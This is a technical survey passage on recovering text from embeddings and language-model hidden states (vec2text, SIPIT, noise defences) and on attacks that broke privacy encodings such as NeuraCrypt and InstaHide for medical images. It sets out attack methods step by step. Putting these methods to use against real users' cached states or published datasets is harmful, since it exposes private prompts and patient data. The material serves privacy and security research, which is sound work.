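A text embedding model turns a whole passage into a single vector, usually for search. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published vec2text, a method for turning such vectors back into text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the method to newer commercial embedding services and describes its two networks, each with 220 million weights. The first converts the vector into 16 artificial tokens and writes a first guess at the text. The second receives the target vector, the guess, the guess's own vector and the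 difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. This step repeats until the guess's vector stops getting more similar to the target. The attacker doesn't need the embedding model's weights, but needs pairs of texts and vectors for training and must query that model for every new guess.

Training a decoder for every encoder takes a lot of resources. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this with a method that searches in two stages for texts whose embeddings are close to the target, then passes the rough results to a correction network. That network doesn't take the target embedding as input. It learns from the typical mistakes the first two stages make on an encoder that the attacker runs locally, so it also works with encoders that didn't exist when it was trained. The vec2vec method from the first section doesn't even need paired data or queries to the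 unknown encoder, but its researchers recovered coarser information, such as the topic of an email.

All these methods produce text that is likely given the vector. Nothing guarantees that every name or number in it is correct.

### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly, using the fact that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs no training, but it requires the model's weights up to some layer and the hidden state at every position in that layer. An attacker might obtain these states from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model's computation between several machines.

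In the language models that SIPIT targets, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm can recover one token at a time.

1. It starts from a vector e that stands in for the embedding of the unknown token.
2. It runs the model on the tokens recovered so far followed by e, compares the result with the observed state, and moves e in the direction that reduces the squared distance.
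3. It picks the untried token whose embedding is closest to e and runs the model with that token.
4. If the resulting state matches the observed one within a tolerance ε, it accepts the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it rules the token out and returns to step 2.

The gradient only determines the order in which the algorithm tries tokens. In the worst case, the algorithm tries the whole vocabulary at every position, which is about a million checks for 20 tokens in GPT-2. Searching over complete prompts instead would mean testing up to 10^94 of them.

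The tolerance must be less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce after the same prefix, so that no observed state can match two tokens. This condition also guarantees recovery from noisy states if the noise at each position is smaller than the tolerance.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Ninety were meaningful sentences, and ten were random tokens.

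| Method | Tokens recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Same checks, tokens in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| HardPrompts, adapted | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

HardPrompts is an earlier gradient method for finding prompts. SIPIT was about 140 times faster than trying tokens in random order, which on average checks half the vocabulary at each position. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

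SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It took 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large, and it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that the algorithm tolerates noise. But if the search used the same rounded weights that produced the states, the rounding added no error, and the result doesn't test noise tolerance.

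### Searching without testing tokens on the way

In July 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* examined a search that tests real tokens only at the end. Like SIPIT, the method moves a vector e until the model's state is close to the observed one, and it needs the same weights and states as SIPIT. Once e has settled or the step limit runs out, the method tests the tokens nearest to e and accepts the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it takes the nearest token.

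The method recovered these shares of ten-token prompts from web pages exactly, again with GPT-2 Small:

| Maximum steps per token | Maximum tokens tested | Prompts | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The paper attributes the rise in exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5% to testing more tokens, but the step limit also doubled. In a separate test that kept the number of candidates at 2,000, exact recovery reached 84% with 2,000 steps, so the extra steps may account for about half of the improvement. The prompt samples also differed.

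On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT's published code recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the continuous search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT stops as soon as a real token fits, so it rarely needs many steps.

In the run with 450 prompts, the method got 542 tokens wrong, and 417 of these began with a space. The most frequent errors were on common words and punctuation such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. According to the paper, the embeddings of common words lie close together, so a tiny error in e is enough to select the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated embeddings and were easier to recover. The paper suggests that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose, though it didn't test this.

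These figures count failures rather than failure rates, so common words would lead the list even if every token were equally hard to recover. Most words in running text also begin with a space in GPT-2's vocabulary. Many of the errors follow from earlier ones, because one wrong token changes the prefix from which the model computes all later states. About 150 prompts failed, with between three and four wrong tokens each.

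An attacker can tell whether the recovery worked without knowing the original prompt. After accepting each token, the method compares the state it produces with the observed state. The accumulated difference stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts and was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrectly recovered ones by the end of the prompt.

### Recovery from the last state alone

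Both algorithms check each token against the state at its own position. Someone who has only the last state can't do this and has to match the whole prompt at once. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

Badger's experiments, described in an earlier section, showed that trained decoders do poorly here. They did better on mathematical text than on general web text. With BERT large, the share of correct tokens was 72% for mathematical text and 40% for web text at 16 tokens, and 10% and 6% at 512 tokens. Badger attributes the difference to less varied text being easier to reconstruct, which means that some of the success comes from what the decoder has learned about such text in advance.

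*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* compared recovering text from a single GPT-2 hidden state with recovering it from the states at every position. A decoder with 57 million weights, trained on 500,000 pairs of single states and their texts, got 7.8% of tokens right and recovered no text completely. A similar decoder given the states at all 32 positions recovered 94% of texts exactly.

A hidden prompt can be recovered from a model's output probabilities instead of its last state. Each vocabulary token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last state, so GPT-2 Small's 50,257 scores are determined by 768 numbers. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this to compress the probabilities without loss, then train a decoder on the compressed probabilities from several successive steps of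 the model's answer. Their method recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many hidden prompts exactly as earlier methods did, raising the share from 17% to 60% in one case. It needs no access to the weights, but it uses several steps, which give more information than one state.

Recovering a prompt from a single state is easy if the attacker has a list of possible prompts that includes the right one. The attacker encodes every candidate and picks the one whose state is closest to the observed state.

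### Hiding the input with noise

A company that stores hidden states could add random noise to them to try to hide the prompts while keeping the model's predictions usable. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* tested this in May 2026 by adding normally distributed noise to the last-token state at a single layer. An attacker who saw the noisy state tried to pick the right text from a list that also contained 50,000 wrong ones. The paper measured usefulness by how often the model's top prediction stayed the same.

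The study tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise. No combination kept at least half of the model's top predictions while limiting the attacker to succeeding at most half the time. There were still none when the first requirement was lowered to 20%, and only three at 10%, all in the early layers of GPT-2 Small.

One might expect better from noise that avoids the directions the predictions depend on. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the expected change in the predicted probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, is approximately

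½ tr(FΣ),

where the Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the predictions respond to a small move in each direction. Noise in directions where F is small costs little. The study put noise into 128 directions in which prompts differ a lot but predictions respond weakly. In Mistral-7B, an attacker who simply picked the nearest state then succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other kinds of noise that disturbed the predictions equally. But an attacker who knows Σ can give the noisy directions almost no weight and compare the states in the remaining ones, and this attacker succeeded every time.

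Suppose the noise is spread over all d directions, the expected KL divergence may be at most K, and the directions are rescaled so that the predictions are equally sensitive to each. The noise variances then add up to at most 2K, so some direction has a variance of at most 2K/d. Two states a distance ρ apart in that direction differ by at least ρ√(d/(2K)) noise standard deviations. With d = 4,096, K = 1 and ρ = 1, that is about 45 standard deviations, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. Real prompts need not differ in that direction, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why all 1,536 combinations failed.

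Strong enough noise hides the text. The study trained decoders on the noisy states at all 32 positions in GPT-2 Small, so they could adapt to the noise.

| Noise | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all directions | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Scaled to each coordinate's sensitivity | 0% | 1.1% |

The noise in the last row is weaker in coordinates that matter more for the predictions. In one test, it also kept the success rate of the attacker with the list of candidates to at most 0.1% for all 32 combinations of model and layer, but noise that strong made the predictions unusable. The study covers only normally distributed noise and one compression method, so it leaves open how well rounding and other kinds of protection would work.

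The paper's alternative is to change the model so that each state has a narrow part, from which the model computes its predictions, and a wide part that serves as memory. Noise can then cover most of the memory without disturbing the predictions much. A model of this kind combined moderate privacy with moderate usefulness, but it predicted text much worse than an ordinary transformer. With about 90 million weights, the split models had a loss of 5.80 to 6.08 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. This is equivalent to choosing among 330 to 440 equally likely tokens instead of 69.

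## Encoding training data to keep it private

Noise strong enough to hide a prompt also ruins a language model's predictions, and sharing training data without revealing it involves a similar conflict. Suppose a hospital wants outside researchers to train a diagnostic model on its X-rays. It could publish an encoded version of each image with the diagnosis, then encode each new patient's X-ray before giving it to the trained model. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues set two requirements for such a scheme. A model trained on the encodings should be about as accurate as one trained on the originals (utility), and it should be hard to learn anything sensitive about the originals from the encodings (privacy).

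### Why utility and privacy conflict

Privacy and accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. An encoder that outputs 0 for every image reveals nothing about the images, and one that leaves them unchanged loses no accuracy. The random codebook from the first section loses no information and is private if it is kept secret, but a classifier trained on its encodings can't generalise. For a classifier to learn, similar images need related encodings, and an attacker can use those relations to identify the images.

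*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that cuts an image into blocks, then uses a secret key to shuffle them, rotate or flip each one, invert the brightness of some and swap their colour channels. If every image uses the same key, the distance between two encrypted images equals the distance between the originals, so methods that rely only on distances lose no accuracy. An image of 1024 × 768 pixels has 3,072 blocks of 16 × 16 and more than 3,072! possible keys, which is too many to try. But someone who has the originals, in any order, can match each encrypted image to its original by comparing distances. Giving each image its own key protects against attackers who know some originals, but it changes the distances that those methods need.

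Publishing the labels also reveals something about the images, because someone who knows only that an MNIST image shows a 7 can guess the average of all the 7s. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, found that this average is often surprisingly close to the original, especially for 0, 1 and 7, although the label is only about 3.3 bits of information. The average CIFAR-10 cat, by contrast, doesn't look much like any particular cat. Hwang, Li and Maeng conclude that no encoding can keep MNIST images less recognisable than these averages and still allow accurate classification, and that a paper reporting otherwise probably tested too weak an attack.

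### How NeuraCrypt encodes X-rays

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, proposed using a neural network with secret random weights as the encoder. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, it works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. It passes each patch separately through several random layers with ReLU units.
3. It adds a random vector that depends on the patch's position, and applies a last random layer. Each patch is now a list of 2,048 numbers.
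4. It shuffles the patches into a new random order for each image.

Each hospital uses the same weights and position vectors for all its images, and together they are its secret key. Each encoded patch retains some information about its position vector, so a classifier can still learn where in the image the patch came from. The classifier was a small vision transformer that ignores the order of its input patches.

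Yala and colleagues tested the scheme for five diagnoses on two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. The baseline was the same transformer trained on the original images.

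| Training data | AUC, originals | AUC, encodings |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 80 | 80 |
| CheXpert | 77 | 79 |
| Both, one encoder | 82 | 83 |
| Both, a separate secret encoder for each | – | 82 |

Encoding the data caused essentially no loss of accuracy, given that results for single diagnoses varied by up to three points between training runs. Two hospitals could pool their data without sharing a key, because the model learned from the labels how the two sets of encodings correspond.

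Yala and colleagues also attacked the scheme. They trained a copy of the encoder to match the overall distribution of the real encodings, without using any matched pairs. The copy's squared error was 0.43 times that of always predicting the average encoding when the encoder was linear, and 4.44 times when it was NeuraCrypt with seven layers, so the attack failed against NeuraCrypt.

### What the privacy theorem assumes

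The paper also proves that a scheme with perfect privacy exists. The scheme picks its encoder at random from all bijections of the finite set of possible images that map each image to one with the same label. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every possible image and its label then learns nothing about the hospital's dataset except the labels.

In the XOR example, four bijections preserve the labels, because we can swap (0, 0) with (1, 1) or not, and swap (1, 0) with (0, 1) or not. If the hospital publishes (1, 1) with label 0, the original is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1). Learning still works, because each encoded input is itself a valid input with its correct label.

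To choose such a bijection, however, the hospital would have to know the label of every possible image, and then it wouldn't need a classifier. NeuraCrypt's encoder doesn't use the labels. Yala and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't extend to their network. They chose a deep network because, by another theorem, composing one family of encoders with another can't reduce privacy. This makes depth a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show how much privacy seven random layers give.

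Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) prove in *NeuraCrypt is not private* that an ideal encoder must be able to distinguish the labels. Suppose that all images with the same label have the same distribution of encodings over the random choice of key, and that each encoding keeps its original's label. Encoding one image with label 0 and one with label 1 many times, with fresh keys, then gives unlimited training data for a classifier of encodings. A new image can be labelled by encoding it many times and taking a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If the classifier does better than chance on each class, the vote can be made as accurate as desired by using more encodings. Anyone who can run such an encoder can therefore extract a nearly perfect classifier from it with two labelled examples.

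### Matching the encodings to the originals

Carlini and colleagues then broke NeuraCrypt in a test its designers had published. The attacker receives a set of original images and their encodings in random order, and has to match each image to its encoding. Random guessing gets one match right on average, however large the set.

The attack starts from a weak clue and strengthens it step by step:

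1. NeuraCrypt's architecture is public, so the attackers sampled their own random encoders and produced any number of patches with matching encodings. They trained two networks to judge whether a patch and an encoded patch belong together. The networks saw only summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the numbers, and were right 70% to 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
2. To compare a whole image with an encoding, they found the best pairing of the patches and added up the scores. This judgement was more than 95% accurate.
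3. They found the best one-to-one matching of all images to all encodings. Only about 2% of the matches were right, because with 10,000 candidates even a 1% error rate gives about 100 false alarms for every true match.
4. They undid the shuffling of the patches. Two encoded patches from the same position have a larger inner product on average, because both contain the same position vector. With the patches in order, comparisons became more reliable, and repeating the steps improved the matching until it was nearly perfect.
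5. They trained a copy of the encoder on the matched pairs, then encoded every original with the copy and looked for the closest published encoding.

Training a copy of the encoder is feasible because each pair gives a lot of information. One encoded image has 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 numbers, and the encoder has roughly 30 million weights, so by this count about 60 pairs determine its weights. Some of the matched pairs may be wrong, but training tolerates a fair number of errors.

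The attack matched every image correctly in all five tests, and adding layers to the encoder didn't prevent this. Three tests used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with encoders of 2, 7 and 15 layers. The other two used 14,643 X-rays from the designers' challenge, with encoders of 2 and 7 layers. Solving the challenge took less than six hours on one machine.

A copy of the encoder is more dangerous than the matches themselves. Someone who has it can check whether a given person's X-ray is in any dataset encoded with the same key, including datasets the hospital publishes later. They can also search for an input that reproduces a given encoding, as they could with any encoder whose weights they know.

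### The dispute over the attack

NeuraCrypt's designers replied that an attacker who already has all the originals has no reason to attack. They had intended the matching test as an intermediate step. They designed the scheme for a setting where the attacker has the encodings and some other public X-rays but not the originals. Their second challenge, which tests this setting, remained unsolved. They attributed the scheme's failure on the matching test to its use of ReLU.

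Carlini and colleagues agreed that they couldn't attack the scheme from encodings alone, but they gave three reasons not to rely on this. Cryptographers normally require a cipher to stay secure when the attacker knows some originals. A real attacker could obtain at least one by getting a scan at the hospital. A hospital can't take back a published dataset, so an attack found ten years later would still expose its patients. They also proved that some schemes pass the second challenge even though anyone can reconstruct the originals from their encodings. The designers disputed this.

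The attack used the full list of originals, so it doesn't show that an attacker with a few scans could find them among thousands of encodings. But the number of weights suggests that an attacker who learned by some other means which encodings belonged to about 60 known images could recover the key and expose everyone else in the dataset.

### General limits on instance encoding

Carlini, Deng and colleagues had earlier studied what any scheme of this kind can achieve. They define privacy mainly by a guessing game. The attacker chooses two inputs with the same label, one of them is encoded, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing correctly minus ½. Because the labels are equal, the game tests only what the encoding reveals beyond them.

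One theorem concerns an attacker trying to tell apart the encodings of two datasets that differ in a single example. If a learner trained on encodings can reach 51% accuracy on original inputs, some attacker has an advantage of about 1/(3n), where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, this is about 0.003 percentage points. That exceeds the negligible advantage cryptographers allow but is too small to be a practical threat.

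A second theorem gives the attacker a much larger advantage when the same encodings can be used to learn many unrelated labels. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no labels, and classifiers trained on the encodings predict each one correctly 90% of the time. The predictions for an encoding will match about 90 of the true labels of the input it came from, but only about 50 of an unrelated input's labels. The attacker picks the input whose labels match more of the predictions. A general-purpose encoding, useful even for tasks its owner hasn't thought of, is therefore especially easy to attack.

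If there is only one label, the encoder could be tailored to it, and could even output just the label. The paper proves, by much the same argument as for NeuraCrypt's ideal scheme, that a scheme that allows accurate classification must then either lose the guessing game or contain enough information to extract a nearly perfect classifier. The second is impossible if nobody can label the data with more than 95% accuracy.

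These definitions don't include secret keys. Carlini, Garg and colleagues observe that the attacks also work on keyed schemes if the attacker can get images of their choice encoded. The theorems also don't rule out the weaker goal of preventing reconstruction, since an attacker who can tell two images apart may still be unable to reconstruct either.

### The attack on InstaHide

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora published in 2020, failed to meet even this weaker goal. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add up to 1, and blends their labels with the same weights. It then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. InstaHide's public challenge contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, and each encoding blended six images.

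Carlini, Deng and colleagues removed the sign flips by taking absolute values. They trained a network on other data to judge whether two encodings share a private image. The network was 91% accurate, and they used it to sort the encodings into 100 groups. They got most of the blending weights from the published labels. This left a system of equations in which the public images acted as noise. They solved it approximately with gradient descent and recovered nearly identical copies of the private images. The attack took less than an hour.

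Blending more images makes the attack work better, because a sum of many public images behaves more like random noise, which averages out. The designers had argued that blending more images would make the scheme more secure.

An attacker who knew the public images could still break the scheme when only one encoding of each image was released. In a test with one private and three public CIFAR-10 images in each blend, a network first predicted the flipped signs. The attackers then repeatedly subtracted the public image most similar to what was left. They identified all three public images in 69% of cases, which gave them a nearly perfect copy of the private image when the network had predicted the signs well.

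### Later schemes

Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) tried to repair their earlier scheme, NeuraCrypt, with *Syfer*, which alternates random layers with layers trained to defeat a matching attack while keeping the encoding invertible. They measure privacy by guesswork. The attacker ranks all pairs of an original and an encoding from most to least likely, and the guesswork is the position of the first correct pair. With 10,000 images, a scheme that reveals nothing would score about 9,999. Syfer scored 8,411 and InstaHide scored 1. The average AUC on Syfer's encodings was 0.78, compared with 0.84 for the same architecture on original images. A method that adds random noise had a guesswork of 1,379 and an AUC of 0.53.

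Guesswork is defined for an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the reported figure comes from a trained network. A better attacker could need far fewer guesses, as happened with NeuraCrypt. In *PEOPL*, Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) instead measure privacy by the entropy of the secret encoder given everything the attacker has seen. This entropy is 2 bits for the four label-preserving bijections of the XOR points. The researchers can't compute it for their random networks, and they advise against using the scheme for sensitive data.

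*Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, Suh and Devadas, 2024) studies whether an encoding can stay learnable while hiding both the data and the secret encoder. It reports better trade-offs between utility and privacy than earlier methods of accounting for leakage. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (Fagan, 2025) proposes encrypting the numbers inside a network with a chaotic system controlled by a key. The method is meant to protect inputs while a model is in use, not published training data. A chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes doesn't by itself make a cipher secure.

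Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, avoids the conflict by giving up open access. In *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025), a service provider trains on encrypted data and the resulting model is encrypted too, so only the key holder can use it. Yala, Quach and colleagues say such methods need 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as running an ordinary model.

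### Bounds on reconstruction

Some researchers have tried to prove a minimum error for every possible reconstruction. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, gave such a bound for differentiable encoders with added noise, and Hwang and colleagues tightened it in August 2026. For an input x with d coordinates and any reconstruction x̂, the new bound is

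average of ‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) tr[(G/σ² + S)⁻¹].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and G is the average of JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. S describes how much an attacker knows about the data in advance, and for normally distributed data it is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The attacker may know the encoder and the distribution of the data exactly.

The older bound was d/tr(G/σ² + S). If the matrix G/σ² + S has eigenvalues 1 and 99, the older bound is 2/100 = 0.02 and the new one is ½(1 + 1/99) ≈ 0.51. The new bound is larger because an encoder that preserves little information about one direction is hard to invert in that direction, however well it preserves the other.

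Without noise, only directions that the encoder ignores for every input contribute to the bound. If the data are normal with variance v in every direction and the encoder ignores half the directions, the bound is v/2. A differentiable encoder that is lossless on the whole input space ignores no direction, so its bound is 0. This theory therefore gives no protection to a lossless encoding without noise, though the encoding may still be hard to invert, since the bound doesn't account for computing power.

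In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack beat the bounds. For normally distributed data and random linear encoders, the best attack matched them exactly. For deep trained encoders, the gap between attacks and bounds was wide, and Hwang and colleagues can't tell whether the bounds are loose or their attacks weak. In practice, they treat directions with very small eigenvalues as ignored. With a threshold of one hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, some attacks beat the bound, so they chose a threshold of one ten-thousandth by experiment. Setting the threshold this way weakens the noise-free result as a guarantee.

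### What encodings alone reveal

Even an attacker who knows the exact distribution of the original data can't always recover it from the encodings alone, because more than one solution may fit them. Nonlinear independent component analysis is a related problem, in which the goal is to recover independent hidden quantities from unknown mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that its solution is never unique without further assumptions.

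For example, suppose each input is a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate every point around the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. This map is invertible and highly nonlinear, but the rotated points have the same distribution as the original ones. An encoder f therefore produces the same distribution of encodings as an encoder that first applies the rotation and then f. An attacker can't determine which of the two was used, however many encodings they have, and the two give different inputs for the same encoding. Hyvärinen and Morioka later proved that most of this ambiguity disappears if the hidden inputs have suitable structure over time.

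Real data usually have far more structure than normally distributed points. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, but a page of encrypted English is enough to break it because some letters and letter combinations are much more common than others. CipherGAN, which Gomez and colleagues published in 2018, learns to break ciphers by training one network to turn encrypted text into plain text and another to do the reverse, using unrelated collections of encrypted and plain text. A third kind of network checks whether the output looks like real text, and translating there and back must restore the original. CipherGAN cracked shift ciphers and Vigenère ciphers, whose shift changes with the position in the text. Both are far weaker than modern ciphers, which are designed to leave no such patterns.

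The vec2vec method of Jha and colleagues applies a similar idea to text embeddings, passing vectors from different encoders through one shared representation. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) simplifies the method, based on the hypothesis that a linear map is enough to translate between two encoders' spaces. It first finds stable landmarks in each space and matches them, then fits a linear map to the tentative pairs and applies it to all the data. Because two unrelated collections have no exactly matching vectors, it matches each vector to an average of several neighbours.

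Both methods rely on text encoders having similarly shaped embedding spaces. NeuraCrypt's random layers have no training that would produce this similarity, and an attempt in the NeuraCrypt paper to match distributions failed. But the encodings have to preserve some of the X-rays' structure for a classifier to learn from them, and the paper suggests that unsupervised translation methods adapted to NeuraCrypt's design might succeed.
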